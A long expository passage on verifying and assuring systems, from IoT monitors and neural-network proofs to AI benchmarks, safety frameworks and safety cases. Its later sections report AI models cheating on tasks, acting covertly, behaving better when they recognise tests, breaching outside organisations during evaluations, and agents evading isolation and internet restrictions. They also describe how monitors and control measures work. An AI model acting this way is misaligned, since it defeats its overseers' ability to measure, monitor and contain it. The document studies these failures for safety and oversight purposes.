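Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour against stated conditions while it operates. Nguyen and his co-authors found that none of the apps they analysed checked whether a device had carried out a command. An app could send "lock" to a door lock with a flat battery and report that the building was secure. A simple monitor would read the lock's state a few seconds later and alert somebody if the door was still unlocked.

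A monitor can also raise an alert when expected signals stop arriving. Suppose the clinic's gateway sends a signal every minute and 1% of these signals are lost at random. Alerting after one missing signal would give about 14 false alerts a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Alerting after three missing signals in a row would give about one false alert every two years and still detect a failed gateway within a few minutes. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the practice should choose the limit from its own records. The alert also has to reach staff without using the gateway.

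Some monitors can prevent harm as well as report it. IoTGuard, a later tool by Celik and his co-authors, checks interactions between apps as they run and can block an action that would violate a policy. Unlike a check before installation, it responds to what the devices report. But it can act on a false reading, and blocking the wrong command could be dangerous.

### Proposals from simulation and elsewhere

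Ören's proposals from the 1980s for repeated consistency checks and automatic audit records would also suit connected devices. In a smart home, repeated checks would mean running a tool such as IotSan each time somebody adds a device or an app, and audit records could show which rule unlocked a door. Neither idea is a tested method for the IoT, but the app-checking studies suggest that repeated checks are feasible for small homes.

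Mertens and Denil have tried simulation methods on physical equipment, but only in a laboratory. The National Academies' committee heard at several meetings that there is more publicity about digital twins than evidence of their success. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation gives examples of what designers should check, but no results from working systems.

Sanjay Sarma, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes two further proposals in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. One is a "cognitive firewall" that uses rules, simulation and artificial intelligence to detect abnormal behaviour by devices. The other is to give each device an avatar, or digital twin, in the cloud. The avatars would communicate with one another, so devices from different suppliers would not need to share a protocol. This could remove many faults at the connections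 between products. But if devices could cooperate only through their avatars, the servers running the avatars would become a common cause of failure, as Petnet's were.

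## Verifying and validating highly capable AI systems

The fire and leak apps were hard to check together, but programmers had written their rules, so a tool could read and compare them. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's most capable AI systems. A network turns its input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, which include the numbers it multiplies by, until the outputs score well on examples or feedback. Large language models have billions of parameters, and engineers usually cannot say what a particular one is for.

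Developers can still verify the training program and the software that runs the finished network, but both can be correct while the network's parameters produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Similarly, a simulation package can correctly run a clinic model that has the wrong consultation time.

Verification also needs a specification. The specification for the clinic's queue program only had to state that no consultation starts early or overlaps with another. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what makes medical advice good, and training examples only illustrate good advice. Engineers therefore verify narrower properties that they can state exactly.

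### A small proof about a network

Suppose the practice trains a tiny network to decide whether its texting program should tell a patient to come now or later. For a patient who reports chest pain, the only other input is *x*, the number of people waiting, in tens. The network calculates:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 1)

score = 1.5 − *a* + *b*

If the score is positive, the patient should come now. The practice wants a proof that the score is positive for every queue of up to 20 people, which means for every *x* from 0 to 2.

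The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5. Since this bound is negative, the method does not prove the property.

It has not found a counterexample either. The bound combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, but *a* is 2 only when *x* is 2, and then *b* is 1. Interval bounds are always safe to rely on, but they can be too loose to be useful because they leave out how the values depend on each other.

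A better verifier splits the problem at *x* = 1 and tracks how *a* and *b* depend on *x*. Below 1, *b* is zero and the score is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. Above 1, the score is 1.5 − *x* + (*x* − 1), which is exactly 0.5. The score is therefore never below 0.5, which proves the property.

The practice could also have tried all 21 queue lengths. Nobody can try every combination of values for a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, so engineers need proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs. But each function of the form max(0, …) may need to be split into two cases, and each split can double the total number of cases.

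### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on such problems. In a typical problem, the tool must either prove that changing each pixel value within a small limit never alters an image classifier's answer, or find a change that does. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with a more general version of the tracking in the clinic example. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample.

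The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and came from a set of problems introduced in 2022. Language models use a design called a transformer, which is harder to verify. The networks in the set for transformer image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the proposers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The competition grew from 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 30 a year later.

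Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers, so it can violate a "proved" property when its score is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

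One set of problems shows how hard it is to specify requirements about language. A chatbot should recognise when somebody asks whether it is a robot, however they word the question. The researchers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the lists. A verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers.

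### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world, which a proof about a network's outputs does not cover. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that, if the world model is right, the system either meets the specification or at least has a probability of violating it that is below some limit.

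They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The following examples come from different points on their scales.

| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a limited safety property |
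| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

For the clinic's texting program, the world model would be a simulation of the queue and how patients respond to messages. The specification might be that nobody with an urgent symptom receives the message "come later".

Because the world model is a simulation, people have to validate it for this use. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how its errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe for *n* steps. Then the real system is safe for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million. People have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because the proof does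 not help with this.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that a world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. Planning also makes the model's own errors more dangerous, because a program that chooses the action with the best predicted result will tend to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. A model that is right about 99% of actions could therefore be wrong about most of the actions the program chooses.

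*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that engineers can analyse formally. It cites research in which the error from simplifying a learned model is measurable. Engineers could use this measurement in a proof, but only within the range where the model has been validated.

### Critics of the proposal

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are physical. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at JPL used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. Their proof did not cover the landing or the effects of a failed transistor. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so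 perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because this would mean simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. This is a good objection to a guarantee about all DNA, but it does not rule out a more limited guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, in which a DNA-making machine provably cannot produce certain known pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of those pathogens, but this would not protect anyone from a new one.

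In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the proposal's supporters have moved the safety problem to the question of whether the world model matches reality, without solving it. He would rather people spent the time working directly on which threats matter and why.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. A world model can set limits on what will happen without predicting it exactly, as long as what happens stays within those limits. Suppose the practice wants to guarantee that a patient with three people ahead never waits more than 45 minutes. It only needs to know that no consultation will last more than 15 minutes, not how long each one will take.

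The clinic example also shows how hard it can be to choose such a limit. In the clinic model, 5% of consultations run past 15 minutes, so a guarantee based on a 15-minute limit would rest on an assumption that often fails. A one-hour limit would almost always hold, but the practice could then guarantee only that the patient would wait no more than three hours, which would be of little use.

The reply adds two safeguards. A runtime monitor can switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when events fall outside the model's limits. Engineers can also prove safety for one short period at a time, showing only that the cautious controller could still take over at the end of each period. Both safeguards suit a machine that can stop or slow down, but would help less if an AI system gave harmful advice whose effects appeared months later.

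Hatfield-Dodds is right that the question of the world model remains, but moving the problem can still be useful because a doctor can dispute a written assumption about consultation lengths, as with any conceptual model. The approach seems most promising where engineers can measure the surroundings and keep them within limits, and least promising where the outcome depends on how people behave.

### What has been built since

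The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled that part shortly before choosing the teams because general-purpose AI systems were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

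His successor, Ammann, sets out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools themselves. The original thesis expressed hope for a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme is focusing first on cybersecurity.

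Some evidence supports this choice. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the current programme's tools are still in development and due by the end of 2027. Its plan describes no working gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI system, so the 2024 proposal remains mostly untested in its ambitious form.

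### Proofs written by AI

The improvement that changed ARIA's plans also makes formal proofs easier to produce. Proof assistants are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it can be done in a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore let an AI system search for a proof without trusting that system, as long as they trust the small checker. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a proof assistant checked its proofs.

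An AI system can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The proof has to cover every case, so the AI system cannot pass by handling only the cases that are tested.

But the specification can still be incomplete. Suppose the practice asks an AI system for a queue program and a proof that it meets the two earlier conditions, no early starts and no overlaps. A program that never calls anyone in would satisfy both, and the proof assistant would accept the proof. The practice would have to add that every patient eventually sees the doctor, and then look for anything else it had taken for granted. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of her programme aims to help people audit them.

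*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a short proof, or certificate, to each action showing that it meets a stated policy. A checker could confirm this without inspecting the agent or repeating its calculations. However, if a badly written policy allows an action it should forbid, that action would also have a valid certificate.

Some safe programs will also fail to get a certificate. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents its title as a theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Certification can still be useful, because developers can restrict themselves to programs that pass. But a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program may reject some useful ones, and whoever runs it will probably face pressure to make exceptions.

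AI systems also write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It was one of the five tools that gave no incorrect answers, although this result covers only the competition's problems.

All this makes ordinary software easier to verify, but it helps much less with large neural networks. A proof about a program does not cover the language model that wrote it. People still have to rely on tests to answer most questions about how a highly capable system behaves.

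### Tests as measuring instruments

Analysts who validate a simulation usually trust the measurements they compare it with, but measurements of general-purpose AI systems are often less trustworthy. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is meant to represent something nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call this a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies several parts of this idea to language models.

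Besides face validity, these include content validity, which means that the tasks cover everything important in the construct. A benchmark of medical advice made up of examination questions would lack it, because it would not test how a system handles real patients, who leave out symptoms and misunderstand replies. Convergent and discriminant validity concern how a test's scores relate to those of other tests.

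*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model to make these last two measurable. In the simplest version, a system's score on a benchmark is its hidden ability multiplied by a loading, plus error:

score = loading × ability + error

If scores and abilities are standardized and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Two mathematics benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. That correlation would be evidence of convergent validity, which means that tests of the same construct agree.

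Suppose the first benchmark also correlates at 0.70 with a translation test. It then has little discriminant validity, because it hardly separates mathematical ability from translation ability. Larger systems may be better at both. Someone choosing a system to check drug doses could not tell from the benchmark score whether the system was particularly good at arithmetic.

High correlations can also come from a shared fault. If several benchmarks draw on the same public problems and developers have trained their systems on those problems, the scores will agree even if they don't measure ability on new problems.

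### Two instruments under examination

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real programming problems, in which a system passes a problem if its code passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 problems that AI systems often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems during training and memorised answers. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully, and the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

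Flawed tests lower the score of a system that solves problems correctly, and memorised solutions raise the score of one that could not solve them unaided. Both faults can also affect the same problem. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests, so a system that scored well above 84% must have passed some of them. It may have found a solution that the tests happened to accept, or remembered the accepted one.

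METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into a different problem in June 2026 when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half of the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the system cheated.

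Scoring can make a large difference. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, the system succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate | The time horizon is |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | Shorter than these tasks |
| Leave them out | 50% | Equal to these tasks |
| Count them as successes | 60% | Longer than these tasks |

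If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a change of 10 percentage points can change the horizon greatly. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the upper estimate was far above that limit.

The right way to count attempts in which the system cheated depends on the intended use. A company that wants the work done should count them as failures. Somebody who wants to know what the system could do if it tried honestly should treat them as closer to missing data. Somebody worried about misbehaviour should report them separately, since they may be the most important result for that purpose.

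### Awareness of being tested

An AI system can pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera. Its test results can therefore depend on whether it recognises the test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert behaviour, such as a system deliberately hiding relevant information. They trained models to avoid it, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In one experimental training run, the share of cases where they did this rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they think they are being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising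 the tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

A system's ability to recognise tests could loosen the 3/*n* bound on its failure rate, which is 0.1% after 3,000 failure-free tests. If the system recognises a share *r* of the tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in tests is (1 − *r*) times its rate in use. The bound on its failure rate in use is therefore 0.1% divided by (1 − *r*).

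| Share of tests the system recognises | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 20.6% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No bound |

With a share of 20.6%, the correction is small. But this share includes only cases where the system writes that it recognises the test, so the true share could be much higher. Systems also probably recognise some tests more often than others. Tests for the most serious misbehaviour may be the easiest to recognise, because they often need an unusual situation, such as a chance for the system to copy its own parameters.

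Newer research looks for signs of awareness inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from ordinary use. For every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the probe always ranks a test prompt above an ordinary one.

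The result shows that all six models contain information that distinguishes tests from use, but it doesn't show that the models act on it. The probe might also be responding to something superficial, such as the multiple-choice format of many tests. To find out whether the models use this information, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changed too.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well aligned a leading model was with its developer's intentions, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. This was the right decision if the evaluator had no other evidence, since a good result would have been hard to interpret. A bad result would still have been informative, because a system that misbehaves even when it recognises a test is unlikely to behave better in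 use.

### Proposed remedies

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use, for example by rewriting artificial prompts or starting from records of real conversations. This also improves content validity. But evaluators cannot be sure they have removed every clue, and they cannot let a system carry out a dangerous action to make the test realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that awareness seems to increase with model size, so the next generation of systems may recognize tests that the current one does not.

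Evaluators can also measure evaluation awareness and report it with the test result, as an engineer reports a sensor's error. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring it in leading language models. Such a benchmark also needs construct validity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from experiments on open models that evaluation awareness covers more than one ability. If so, a system could score low on one measure of it and still recognise important tests.

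A more direct method, called steering, changes the network's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it would in use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), researchers first trained a model to add labels called type hints to its code only when it recognised a test. With steering, the model left them out even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. Because the researchers had created this difference between test and use, they knew what the model would do in use and could check that steering had revealed it.

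Evaluators of an ordinary system do not have that answer to check against. If steering makes misbehaviour appear, they have to find out whether it revealed what the system would do in use or caused the misbehaviour by disturbing the network. If nothing changes, steering may have failed to remove the awareness. Comparing the result with steering in random directions should show how much disturbance alone changes behaviour. To find out whether the steered system's behaviour predicts behaviour in use, evaluators still need records of that use, which do not exist before release.

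## Quality assurance and failure avoidance for highly capable AI systems

AI developers have to decide whether to train, use and release a system before they have records of how it behaves in use. They mostly make these decisions themselves, under criteria they wrote, whereas for a simulation somebody other than the modeller often makes the final decision.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

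A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer will manage the most serious risks from its systems. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the usual logic. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it.

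This goes further than NASA's modelling standard, which requires people to report a model's weaknesses but sets no minimum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies include conditions for halting development and deployment. But developers can change these policies. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

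The commitments also depend on measuring capabilities correctly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that developers have not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. She also wants ways to hold developers accountable for false negatives, in which they rate a dangerous model as safer than it is. Balci would call this a Type II error. Much of the harm from such an error may fall on people who never agreed to rely on the model.

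A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, much like a validation report. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He argued in October 2026 that the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care, and that new rules alone would not fix the culture. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's account, but Robinson was well placed to see how much time the reviews got.

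*All the lab's AI safety plans* lists the internal bodies that review such decisions at AI developers as of 2025. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind has several safety councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to leadership and a board committee. Balci and colleagues considered a reviewer truly independent only if the sponsor hired the reviewer. An AI developer is usually its own sponsor, so no outside customer can hire a reviewer before training starts.

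### Outside evaluators and internal dissent

In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that developers still did much of the testing themselves. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

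Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

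The right to publish unfavourable findings gives Apollo some of the managerial independence that Balci and colleagues recommended. Its technical independence is more limited, because OpenAI chooses which models and data to provide in the first stage. The quoted terms do not let Apollo stop a training run or a release. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

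*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a developer's proposal for regulation and observes that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. It also argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the proposal's other duties, but that the proposal covers liability only as a single principle. In 2002, Balci and colleagues asked who would be liable for an approved model's mistakes, and the question is still open for AI.

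Employees can also act as a check. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism, and that their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three broke rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, but a developer that relies mainly on internal checks needs employees who are willing to object, so the effect on the remaining staff matters either way.

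### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including by restricting or withdrawing a model. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

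In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | Who can refuse use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of a military simulation | The authority responsible for its use | Preferably a reviewer hired by the sponsor | The accrediting authority |
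| Developer's safety framework | The developer | Mostly the developer's staff | The developer's leadership |
| California's Act | The developer, within legal requirements | The developer, with incident reports to the state | The developer |
| EU AI Act | The EU, with details left to the developer | The developer and the Commission | The developer or the Commission |
| White House accord | The signatories and the government | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The developer |

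OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. This scope leaves out some of the situations in which models caused trouble in 2026, because several incidents happened during training or testing.

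### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use the method to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

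One of the claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The argument for this claim could have three steps, each with its own evidence:

1. Monitoring software recorded nearly all internal use. The evidence is a comparison of its records with the company's records of computer use.
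2. The software would probably have flagged an attempt. The evidence is a test in which staff planted fake attempts and counted how many the software flagged.
3. None of the flagged cases was a real attempt. The evidence is the file on each investigation.

Suppose the software monitors 90% of the system's use and flags 80% of planted attempts. If real attempts were as easy to detect as planted ones, it would catch 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of them. The chance of missing a single attempt is 28%, and the chance of missing all of three independent attempts is 0.28³, or about 2%. If the software flags nothing, that is therefore good evidence against three or more attempts but weak evidence against one. The developer should either improve the monitoring or make a weaker claim about whether attempts occurred.

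Real attempts may also be harder to detect. If the software flagged only 40% of them, it would catch 36% overall and have a 26% chance of missing all three attempts. Writing out the argument makes this assumption easy to find and challenge.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. The system may use tools and run code while it learns, so it can cause harm long before release. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because developers cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

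The technical guidelines cover alignment (making a system behave as intended), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own isolated environments to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide what it is doing from monitors.

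According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training should be accountable for the case and for responses to incidents, including in their performance reviews. To help avoid failures, OpenAI also wants quality assurance to include pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and explain how it happened.

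The veto makes this proposal stronger than a requirement to report risks. But the reviewers work for the same company and may rely on the same test results, so their approvals are not independent checks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally also let the board and technical staff stop a run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

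### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want permission to proceed, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors had caused no serious harm.

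thezvi thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that it relies on enumerating risks, since a developer can address every listed risk and still miss one that isn't on the list. He also wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This is a sensible addition because blocked attempts show what a model might do if the safeguard failed.

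The argument is still worth writing down despite both objections. But much of the benefit is lost if only the people who wrote the safety case and their managers read it. A critic has to see it in time and have the authority to delay the work, whereas Haddon-Cave reviewed the Nimrod's safety case only after the accident.

### Hazard analysis of an AI agent

Developers can look for missing risks more systematically with STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe commands and their causes. Simon Mylius applied it in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He started from a published sketch of a safety case, by Tomek Korbak and others, for an AI agent that a company uses internally and that might try to send confidential data outside the company.

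Mylius listed ways the controls around the agent could be unsafe, selected some, and traced the scenarios that could lead to them. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommended using it alongside capability thresholds and tests, partly to check what those methods leave out.

For example, suppose a program alerts an employee when an AI agent does something suspicious, and the employee can shut the agent down. If a hundred other alerts are waiting, the employee may act too late. Testing the alert and the shutdown switch separately would not reveal this problem, because both work. An analyst who asks when a shutdown command would come too late is more likely to notice it, and could make the agent pause automatically after an alert until the employee responds.

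This is useful evidence that STPA applies to AI agents, but Mylius analysed a hypothetical system. His study does not show how many accidents the method would prevent, or whether another team would have found the same causes by spending the extra time on an ordinary review.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as having escaped testing. Anthropic's reference to misconfiguration suggests that people had also set up the tests incorrectly.

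If the specification required the tests to have no access to outside systems, verification should have prevented the breaches. Before each evaluation, staff could have run a harmless program in the test environment to check that it could not reach them. If the specification did not require isolation, the environment could have passed verification and still been dangerous. A hazard analysis that started from harm to an outside organisation would have been more likely to reveal the missing requirement.

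Quality assurance should have made sure that somebody did these checks every time. Incidents involving several models and organisations suggest a weakness in the procedure rather than an isolated mistake. Failure avoidance would also include a monitor that stops the evaluation when it detects outside traffic, in case isolation fails. The incidents therefore seem to stem mainly from inadequate verification of the test environment and from quality assurance that did not enforce it. Better validation of the models' test scores would not have protected the three organisations.

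In a larger incident that month, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any risk estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been far too low, because they could share what they learnt.

In its November account, OpenAI writes that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors their tool use and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environments. Models used as attackers can find gaps that people miss. But if the attackers and monitors were trained in similar ways, they may miss the same flaws, so the company also needs human testers and different kinds of software.

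### Pausing training

Developers can prevent some failures by stopping work until they have better safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller-scale experiments.

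A pause reduces later risk only if people use it to change something. Suppose a ten-week training run has a 1% chance of a serious incident each week. The chance of at least one incident is about 10%, and a two-week pause without changes only delays that risk. If better isolation halves the weekly risk, the total falls to about 5%. OpenAI's work during the pause was therefore more important than the length of the pause.

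Despite the improvements, an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training on its most capable models. This second pause shows that a developer should test its safeguards again after restarting, although the earlier work may have prevented worse incidents.

Operators also need a way to stop individual training runs quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A real attack could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for software. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The company estimates that monitoring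 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

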